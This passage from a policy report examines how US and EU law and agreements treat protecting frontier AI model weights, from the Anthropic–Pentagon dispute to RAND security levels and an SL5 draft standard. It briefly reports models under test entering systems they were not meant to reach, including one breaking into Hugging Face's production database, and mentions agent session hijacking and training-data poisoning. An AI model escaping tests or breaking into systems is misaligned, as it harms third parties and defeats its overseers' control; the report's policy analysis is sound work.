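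On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

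After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth later made the designation formal under two laws, one of which Congress wrote in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging the military's computer systems.

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier that might interfere with a weapon. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also said the company had wanted officials to call for permission when they needed an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic answered that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first.

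Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than similar AI models, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the company. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also pointed to an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

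In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the other law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*) and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). This fear is more plausible than the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off in battle, because Anthropic decides how to train the next version, although every company that sells the Pentagon an AI model has the same control over its own.

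Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

#### What a security law would change

These two cases make the fear of political control the best supported of the labs' objections. Officials used a power meant for exports to recall a product at home, and they used a power meant for saboteurs against Anthropic, which disagreed with them about a contract. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

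But the officials used existing laws, and neither law concerned a required security level. Labs will remain just as exposed to those laws even if they defeat every security bill. A new statute could help them if it specified what officials may demand and gave labs a quick way to challenge those demands. Anthropic took roughly this view on the night of the June order, when it said that government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

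Anthropic's framework, which it published the same month, offers three ways to limit an agency:

- The agency would have to go to court for a penalty, with temporary measures available in an emergency.
- It could act only on a fixed list of violations, not on its own view of the risk.
- It would have to treat equally capable models alike.

Under those limits, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in court why Fable was more dangerous than other models that could do the same things. The limits would also slow officials down when they were right to act. If the NSA learned from a secret source that a foreign intelligence service was inside a lab's network, it might need the lab to disconnect its servers that afternoon but be unable to reveal how it knew. Temporary orders that lapse unless a judge approves them would cover most such cases.

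The wording of the required security level also affects how easily officials can abuse the law. An inspector has little room for favoritism when checking whether a lab requires two people to approve each copy of the weights, but a great deal when judging whether the lab would probably stop a foreign intelligence service, because experts honestly disagree about that and nobody can prove the answer. Labs prefer flexible rules because they go out of date more slowly, but these rules are also the easiest for a hostile official to abuse. Even a carefully limited security law would leave the export and procurement powers as they are, unless Congress narrowed those as well.

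## What do current laws and agreements require of the labs?

No American or European rule for frontier AI sets a security level that every lab must reach. California has required large labs to publish their security practices since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do the same in January 2027. The European Union requires "adequate" protection and can fine a company that falls short. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements, under which officials or auditors examine what a model can do and how it behaves.

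| Instrument | Does it cover guarding the weights? | Does it name a level? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Yes; a lab must publish its practices and follow them | No | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, on California's model | No | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
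| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Through the lab's published framework | No | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act, in force | Yes; protection must be "adequate" | No | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, optional | Yes, in detail | No; each company names the attackers it will stop | The AI Office, helped by outside security reviews | The company loses the easiest way to show that it obeys the act |
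| US defense authorization act for 2026 | Yes, for AI that the Pentagon buys | No; the Pentagon writes the standards | The Pentagon | Whatever the contract provides |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | It promises government help | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| CAISI testing agreements | No | No | CAISI tests the models | No penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August 2026 framework | Only around the government's own access | No; the classified thresholds concern a model's abilities | Federal testers | No known penalty |
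| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | No | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | No legal penalty |

The federal arrangements therefore leave the protection of weights almost entirely to the labs. State and European laws cover it, but they let each lab decide how strong the protection should be.

### California's law enforces what a lab has written

SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the lab's approach to ten matters, including its cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by "internal or external parties".

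This wording is broader than some of the labs' own policies. It covers insiders, many of whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes, and tampering, which RAND's 2024 scale leaves out. It doesn't cover algorithmic secrets. But a lab meets this duty by describing its practices, and the statute sets no minimum standard for them. A lab could lawfully write that it expects to stop criminals but not foreign intelligence services, much as xAI has done.

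The law has more force once a lab has published its framework, because California can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable. If a lab's framework says that two people approve every copy of its weights, and an engineer skips the second approval, the lab has probably broken the law. A lab that promised only to maintain appropriate access controls could routinely let one person copy the weights and still argue that it had complied.

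Lawyers at any lab have good reason to prefer vague commitments. Google DeepMind's promise of controls "generally aligned" with RAND's levels would be hard to break, and so would xAI's list of procedures it "may utilize". A lab can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025, a week before applying it, and the law would have allowed this had it been in force.

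The fines are small for companies of this size. The hypothetical lab with $2 billion at stake saved $400 million by spending what was best for itself rather than for everyone, and a penalty of $1 million per violation would barely affect that choice. A public lawsuit over broken security promises might matter more to the lab, especially if it sells to banks or governments.

Outsiders will also struggle to spot a violation. A lab may redact parts of its framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't provide for server inspections, so California would most likely learn of a violation from a break-in or an employee. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

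The law is weakest on theft. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of the weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This rule would not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and quietly studied it, however valuable the model was.

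### New York and Illinois add people who check

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. It called for protections against unauthorized access "including by sophisticated actors", and it required labs to report a theft of model weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53.

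New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents. It is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers. The department already enforces detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, including a requirement to report many incidents within 72 hours, so it has more security experience than most state agencies that might have been given the job. The new office could use that experience to ask hard questions about a vague framework, but the act doesn't set a required level of protection for judging the answers.

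Illinois's law, SB 315, resembles California's but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to do so. The audits should make it riskier for labs to make false claims about security, because someone outside the lab will have looked at the evidence.

How much an audit improves security depends on the standard the auditor applies. Suppose a lab's framework promises access logs and an annual break-in test, and the auditor finds both. The lab passes, although an intelligence service might still get in easily. A second lab promises to stop insiders and fails because two of its controls don't work, even if it is more secure than the first. Such audits help most when every lab has to meet the same standard, and SB 315 doesn't set one for protecting weights.

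All three state laws could also stop applying. Khan says OpenAI's proposal to Congress would write them into federal law and override the state versions. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress replaces them.

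### Europe requires adequate protection

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that requires labs to protect their models, not only to describe their protections. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Its introductory text mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The act therefore covers some of the algorithmic secrets that SB 53 omits.

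This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, and its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models. These powers give labs a serious financial reason to comply, but to do so they have to work out what "adequate" means.

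A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice must write a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defenses are intended to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The goal must also take account of its models' current and expected capabilities. The company should therefore set a more ambitious goal for a model that could automate AI research than for a basic chatbot.

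The code then lists measures that a company must adopt, or replace with others that achieve the same purpose. Several resemble items on RAND's lists:

- It keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and during transfer.
- It reviews who has access at least every six months.
- It runs background checks on people who can reach the weights or might reasonably gain access to them.
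- It hires outside specialists to review its security, and has its networks and buildings tested by people who try to break in.

A lab that did all this well would be much of the way to SL3. But it would still have chosen which attackers to defend against, and the phrase "other expected threat actors" leaves room for argument about whether states count. A lab could say it doesn't expect a top-priority operation against its model. The AI Office could disagree, but the code contains no number that would settle the dispute.

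The code requires signatories to defend against insider threats, but it doesn't say how skilled or well placed an insider the defenses must stop. A lab could cover an ordinary salesperson who tries to copy files and exclude the engineer who runs the servers. Anthropic signed the code about two months after it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. That change may be compatible with the code, but the AI Office has good reason to ask Anthropic which insiders its Security Goal covers.

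OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign, but Article 55 still applies to it. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it protects its models adequately in another way, which is probably more work and less certain.

The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable as far as misuse goes, but as open models improve, it will exempt more of a lab's older closed models, including some that could still reveal how the lab builds its newer ones. The act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so a lab could also argue that a powerful model it uses only inside its American offices isn't covered.

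### When a lab would have to report a theft

Under the European code, signatories have five days after discovering a serious security breach to send the AI Office a first report, even if nobody was hurt. If a signatory lab discovered on March 10 that an engineer had sold its newest weights to a foreign intelligence service, the report would be due by March 15.

In New York, the lab would have until March 13 to report the theft if it qualified as a critical safety incident under state law. In California, the lab would have no reporting deadline while the buyer only ran the model in secret. If the buyer used the model in an attack on a hospital six months later and a patient died, California's 15-day reporting period would begin when the lab discovered the connection, which it might never do. The White House Accord sets no deadline for reporting a theft.

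So European officials could learn that an American model had been stolen before any American agency had a legal right to know. The lab would probably call the FBI anyway, because it would want the engineer arrested. But OpenAI didn't publicly disclose the 2023 intrusion into its messaging systems, and a lab that is unsure whether it has lost anything has a reason to wait.

### Contracts, trade secrets and exports

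Some older laws also give labs a reason to protect their information. American trade secret law, for example, protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". Prosecutors had to prove that Google had done so before a jury could convict Linwei Ding of stealing its files. A lab that left its weights on an open server might be unable to sue the person who took them. This standard is low, however, and Google's measures met it even though Ding copied files for about a year.

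The defense authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, could lead to stricter requirements. Congress told the Pentagon to write a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" for the AI it buys. The framework must cover insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft, and should be strictest for the most capable systems, which foreign attackers are most likely to want. The Pentagon is supposed to build on its existing contractor rules and weigh the cost of new ones.

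This is the closest Congress has come to mandating a security level. Congress left the Pentagon to decide how strong the protection must be, and a lab has to comply only when the standards appear in its contract. Unless the standards cover every copy of the same weights, a lab could keep the military's copy in a well-guarded facility and leave the commercial copy where it was, and a thief would target the weaker site. The Pentagon also can't use contracts to bind a lab it refuses to buy from, and it has tried to exclude Anthropic in this way.

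Export law briefly went further when the Biden administration, in its last days, issued a rule that would have required licenses to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries and set security conditions for data centers abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. When the Commerce Department used export powers against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, it was concerned with who could use the models and what they could do with them. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) describes the government as working with Anthropic to "fortify security" before the models returned, but the known technical fix was a better filter against misuse, not protection against theft.

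### Washington stopped asking about the weights

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers of the largest models to report to the federal government on "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". The order set no minimum standard, but it would at least have given officials a description from each lab to compare. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

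That July, the Trump administration published *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan. It says that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies should work with developers to "actively protect AI innovations from security risks", including hackers and insiders. It also calls for technical standards for high-security data centers that the military and intelligence agencies would use. These aims are useful, and Anthropic had asked for some of them, but the plan only recommends actions for federal agencies and doesn't bind the labs.

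CAISI's agreements with the labs cover testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, and gave it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025, its staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI was testing how the product protects its users, so it learned little about whether someone could steal the underlying model.

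On June 2, 2026, Trump extended this testing by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order provides for classified tests of AI models and for stronger defenses against hacking. A model whose abilities pass a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft called for 90 days.

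The order does recognize the problem of theft. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the House Republican Policy Committee's one-page summary of the order of the same title, says that the order's policies include protecting American intellectual property from foreign adversaries and that agencies must develop cybersecurity standards for advanced AI systems. Such standards could eventually cover a lab's own servers, but the access period, the part that directly affects a lab's schedule, is for testing the model.

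The immediate issue for companies was scheduling. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, suggested that they consider allowing for the 30-day government access period in their release plans. A lab could use that time to strengthen security at the data centers that will receive the weights, but the access period does not require it to.

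Access before release also comes late for security. A thief can take a model as soon as training has produced something worth stealing, and staff may use it internally for weeks before customers do. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who called the 30-day period a "reasonable compromise" but thought the bigger question was what the government could see of models in internal use. Kasten said that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it. If so, officials couldn't have known during that month to warn Anthropic about spies seeking the model.

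Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn toward a "more cautious, custodial stance". That phrase fairly describes the administration's attitude to releases, but it fits less well with its approach to protecting model weights. The 2023 order had asked labs for more information about that protection than officials now seek through pre-release testing.

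### The August framework

The June order left the details of testing to a framework, which the White House finished in early August 2026. Officials went through it privately with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but declined to publish it. According to *US spares Chinese AI models from safety testing framework*, it is meant to test whether America's most advanced models can be used for hacking. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and an official wouldn't say how the government would disclose results or when testing would begin.

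According to the same article, the government's access is covered by confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections. These are the only part of the federal testing arrangements known to deal with guarding a model, and they address the risks that testing itself creates. A tester who uses the model through a locked connection to the lab's servers adds little risk, but one who receives the weights creates another place to steal them from. The government can also choose "trusted partners" for early access, which could add risk. In April, a group of outsiders got into Mythos with the help of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

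Officials could publish who must do what, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal, while classifying only the test questions and scores. Banks, similarly, know the procedures their examiners follow without seeing every question in advance. The government has decent reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A lab that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of the hacking abilities that worry the government would interest foreign intelligence services.

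Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in *Fortune* and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the process should be public and transparent because it gives the government priority access to frontier models.

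Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs were unhappy to be left out, and that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who got a head start. A large lab that attended the briefing can plan its next release around the threshold, while a small one may train a model for months without knowing whether it will count as a covered frontier model. A small lab that expects to cross the threshold also has to guess what protections the government will want around the test, with fewer lawyers and security staff to help.

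The secrecy also makes the framework a poor basis for a security standard. Suppliers can't build products to meet requirements they haven't seen, and insurers and customers can't ask whether a lab meets them. Foreign governments can't copy the rules either, although the United States would benefit if European data centers that store American weights followed them. The framework also covers only American models, so it burdens American labs but not their Chinese competitors.

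### What the White House Accord covers

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through its four layers:

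- The company sets up internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. The controls should also keep its models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
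- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

In this account, none of the four layers covers weight theft, dishonest employees, or staff vetting. "Cybersecurity" appears as a danger that the model poses to others. The layers offer less on lab security than the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House, which included a promise to protect unreleased weights.

The accord's focus reflects incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test reached systems they were not supposed to enter. An accord that officials wrote after a major theft would probably have looked different.

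Some of the promised controls may still help against thieves. If the machine running a model has no route to the internet, the model can't break into another company's computers, and a spy who has gained control of the machine will find it harder to send the weights out. Careful logs would show both kinds of misbehavior. These controls give a lab some protection from theft with almost no extra work. Software that monitors the model's reasoning for signs of trouble gives much less, because an engineer can copy the weights without running the model.

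*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, which the events of June had shown could do real harm.

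Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Trump put a task force in charge under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Clayton's agencies know more than anyone else in government about who is trying to steal from the labs, so the force could easily add theft to its agenda. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official opposing Anthropic in a contract dispute, who now also helps oversee Anthropic's safety promises.

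The force met the six companies on December 3 and set the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
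| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

There is no deadline for the auditor's findings, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and see no report for a year. The board meeting is only a goal. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the internal controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". The minimum standards due in January apply to those controls, so a company could meet them in full without changing who can copy its weights.

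The choice of auditor will matter for the same reason. A company that wants to know whether its model deceives people should hire specialists in testing models, who may know little about breaking into servers. The accord doesn't prevent a company from hiring a second firm for that work, or one firm with both skills. But a company that does only what it promised will probably get a careful report on its model and no outside opinion on its servers.

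Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both build their own models and run data centers for other labs. Their absence matters less for an agreement about model behavior than it would for one about theft. Labs keep copies of their weights in cloud companies' data centers, so any future agreement on protecting the weights would need to include the cloud companies too.

### Bills before Congress

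Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, and the bills introduced in 2026 mostly concern testing, audits and dangerous behavior. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a draft bill on independent audits. Hashim thought it might be a deal worth making, but that "Washington's dysfunction" would probably keep it from advancing.

Trahan also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill pending in August that would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. She told *Fortune* that governing AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Under a civilian agency, the rules would be easier to challenge than the August framework is. But the agency would still need classified information from the intelligence services to judge whether a lab could stop a foreign spy, and it would have to keep some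 of its reasons secret.

Another House bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a "kill switch" for dangerous models. It followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill excludes structured testing, so the power might not have applied even to that incident. The kill switch would be of little use after a model was stolen, because officials could order an American lab to shut down its own copy but couldn't shut down one in a foreign intelligence service's data center.

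## How could a shared standard be written, checked and enforced?

Current rules let each lab decide how well to protect its model weights, so an auditor in Illinois and an official in Brussels have no common standard to apply. For a shared standard to work, someone would have to set requirements, check that labs meet them, and act when they don't. Other American industries already have such compliance regimes. Mitch and colleagues compared eight of them for RAND in 2025 and used the lessons to sketch four approaches for AI.

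| Regime | What it protects | Who runs it | Can a company stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licensing | Power reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No; a plant can't operate without a license |
| Chemical sites, until 2023 | Places that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals | CISA | No |
| Power grid | Large power plants and transmission lines | An industry body and a federal commission | No, since 2005 |
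| Health records | Patients' data | Department of Health and Human Services | No |
| Payment cards | Card numbers and related data | A council set up by the card industry | Only by not handling cards |
| Classified contracts | Secret and top secret information | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Yes, by turning down classified work |
| Defense contracts | Sensitive but unclassified information | The Pentagon | Yes, by turning down the work |
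| Federal cloud services | Agencies' data on companies' servers | General Services Administration | Yes, by not selling to agencies |

The study draws on 17 interviews held between January and March 2025. Few of the interviewees were current lab employees, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk because a new administration had just taken office. The study covers mainly American regimes.

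A more serious limit is that companies publish little about how often attackers get in, so Mitch and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about which regime produces the best security. Their cases are good evidence about what makes companies follow rules, but much weaker evidence that compliance keeps attackers out.

### Who runs it

Mitch and colleagues divide a regime into four parts: leadership, requirements, verification and enforcement. When one part is weak, they found, fewer companies comply.

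The electricity industry began its voluntary scheme after a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. The industry's own body could not punish companies that broke its rules, and Congress made the rules mandatory in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The industry body still drafts the rules, and a federal commission approves and enforces them. This keeps engineers involved, but it may also make the rules weaker. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the grid's cybersecurity rules left out some practices that a leading standards organization recommended.

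The chemical program had the opposite problem: federal officials ran it, but by 2020 they had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, according to another GAO audit. Some chemical companies told the auditors that the guidance no longer applied to them. The program's legal authority expired in 2023, so CISA can't enforce even the old version. Guidance written a decade before 2026 would predate the transformer and be of little use to an AI lab. An AI law could guard against this by making the detailed measures expire unless the agency reviews them, while leaving the agency's authority in place.

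A regime also needs enough staff. At the health department, the number of investigators for health-data cases fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point only 60 were left, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. The rules cover more than a million organizations, or about 17,000 for each of those 60 investigators. Frontier AI would be far easier to cover, because an agency with 60 inspectors could assign five to each of a dozen labs. But government pay would make it hard to hire people who understand both chips and espionage.

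Slow approvals are also a problem because agencies may not wait for them. The program that approves cloud services for federal use couldn't keep up with applications, and some agencies used services it hadn't approved. The government's 18-month vetting of Anthropic for secret work suggests that AI approvals could be just as slow. An agency could reduce delays by approving a lab's buildings, networks and procedures instead of each model, since a lab might release four models in 18 months but doesn't rebuild its data centers for each one.

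### Rules about measures and rules about results

A standard can be prescriptive, meaning it specifies which security measures a company must install and how, or outcome-based, meaning it sets what the company must achieve and lets it choose the method. The rules for classified contracts are mostly prescriptive, and one security manager told Mitch and colleagues that this made the rules easier to understand and follow. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid.

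The chemical program set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft and controlling who gets in. Each site wrote its own plan for achieving them, and officials reviewed the plan. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals for research. A rule requiring a fence around every site would suit a factory, but the university would do better to lock and watch one building than to fence off an open campus.

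AI labs differ in how they get their computing. Google designs its own chips and owns many of its data centers, while Anthropic rents much of its computing from other companies. A rule about who may enter a server hall would mean something different for each. This favors a standard that sets outcomes rather than methods, and there are few enough labs to make reviewing each one's plan practical. In health care, by contrast, many small clinics struggled to write the risk assessments that flexible rules required.

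But outcomes are harder to check. One of the example rules in the RAND study would require a lab to prevent sophisticated state hackers from copying or tampering with its weights. An inspector can ask specialists to try to break in, but a failed attempt proves little. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 20 percent chance of success against a certain lab. If five equally skilled teams tested the lab independently, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five would fail and the lab would look secure. The inspector also has to judge the lab's security plan, and experts disagree about what would stop a state.

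Prescriptive rules, however, go out of date, and a company can follow every one and still be vulnerable. The payment-card industry has a useful compromise. Its rules are detailed, but a company that can't apply one as written may use a different measure if it shows that the measure achieves the same objective. The European code of practice gives AI companies a similar choice. This leaves the work of proving equivalence to companies that want to deviate, while the rest can follow the rules.

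A standard for frontier labs should probably prescribe the measures that no lab has a good reason to do differently. Every lab can keep a complete list of where its weights are, require a second person to approve each copy, and store access logs where nobody can edit them. An inspector can check all three in a day or two. Above that minimum, the standard would name the attacker to defend against and let each lab argue for its own defenses. Mitch and colleagues propose a law that combines prescriptive and outcome-based rules in much the same way. Its prescriptive minimum would roughly match SL3, and its outcome-based rules would aim for SL3 to SL4.

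Some regimes also set stricter rules where the danger is greater. The chemical program applied only to sites that held enough of a listed chemical, and the cloud program has low, moderate and high levels. Doing the same for AI would require a way to measure how dangerous a model is or how much somebody wants to steal it, which is much harder than measuring how much of a chemical a site holds.

### How much of the standard exists

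Mitch and colleagues took the 126 security measures on RAND's lists for SL2 to SL4 and looked for each one in five existing documents, including NIST's main catalog of security measures, the payment-card rules and the NSA's guidance on deploying AI. Ordinary measures such as access control were well covered. Several of the measures most specific to guarding a model had no formal standard:

- monitoring every interaction with the weights, and detecting outputs designed to smuggle them out;
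- keeping the weights encrypted while the chips use them;
- running software inside the network that constantly tries to steal the weights, as a test;
- vetting investors and others with influence over the company;
- building four independent layers of security around the weights.

The RAND team published only the most important gaps and gave no total. Filling them would take different kinds of work. Encrypting weights while they are in use across hundreds of thousands of chips is an engineering problem, and the team recommends pilot projects before anyone writes a final standard. Vetting investors requires no new technology, only agreement on what to ask them and when to refuse their money.

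NIST is the natural body to fill the gaps, and its catalog already has a suitable mechanism. Many entries contain blanks. One, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions, and the organization fills in which ones. An overlay is a document that fills in the blanks for a particular kind of user and adds advice. An AI overlay could therefore apply the two-person rule to copying model weights, without anyone having to write a new standard from scratch.

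NIST has been slow to produce the overlay that labs need. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a series of AI overlays, and it hoped to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year starting that October. As of October 20, 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only the concept paper and an annotated outline from January. An October update had given the project that name to match the administration's new term for AI. The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast demand or flag suspicious payments. Security controls for AI developers are last on the list of five planned topics.

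Even a finished overlay would be optional, because NIST documents usually become binding only when a law, a contract or another agency refers to them.

A second NIST project is further along. In July 2026 NIST and CAISI published a draft on data centers, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), for public comment. Guo and Tomlinson analyze threats to the computers, storage and networks that train and run models, and suggest defenses such as limits on how fast data can leave. They note that established standards specifically for AI data centers are lacking. Their draft leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the suppliers and the staff to other work. It contains no requirements that a lab could comply with, but NIST plans to base later guidelines on it.

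Mitch and colleagues describe NIST's "Zero Drafts" pilot project, which produces rough early versions of AI standards to speed up a process that NIST knows is slow. They warn that a hurried draft may fix a practice in place before anyone knows whether it is the best one. NIST could first publish drafts for routine measures such as access logs, where this risk is small, and leave measures such as encrypted computing on new chips, where the risk is larger, for later.

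Outsiders have suggested interim measures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI chips and their networks need something different. It adds that, except in classified facilities, current data center standards rarely deal well with stray electronic signals, which a spy can pick up from outside. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is mainly about hidden backdoors in models, proposes that NIST and CAISI write voluntary standards in tiers. Two of the tiers would match SL4 and SL5 on RAND's 2024 scale but cover tampering, whereas RAND's scale covers only theft.

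#### The SL5 draft

The most demanding text comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from the labs. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. The standard is an overlay on the NIST catalog and includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized hardware. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

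The design has an outer network that can link several sites but has no connection to the internet. This network contains "weight enclaves", small isolated areas that hold the weights and run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Researchers can try out unfinished code in the outer network but not in an enclave. Each enclave must fit inside one building, and a physical limit on outgoing data means that anything large has to leave on encrypted disks.

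This last rule could be very expensive. Labs increasingly train one model across several data centers, which exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft, staff might have to carry disks between cities every day, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may not be feasible. They list this problem as an open question, along with whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, since the best current methods don't stop a sophisticated attacker. They also point out that the built-in protections of Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't cover physical attacks.

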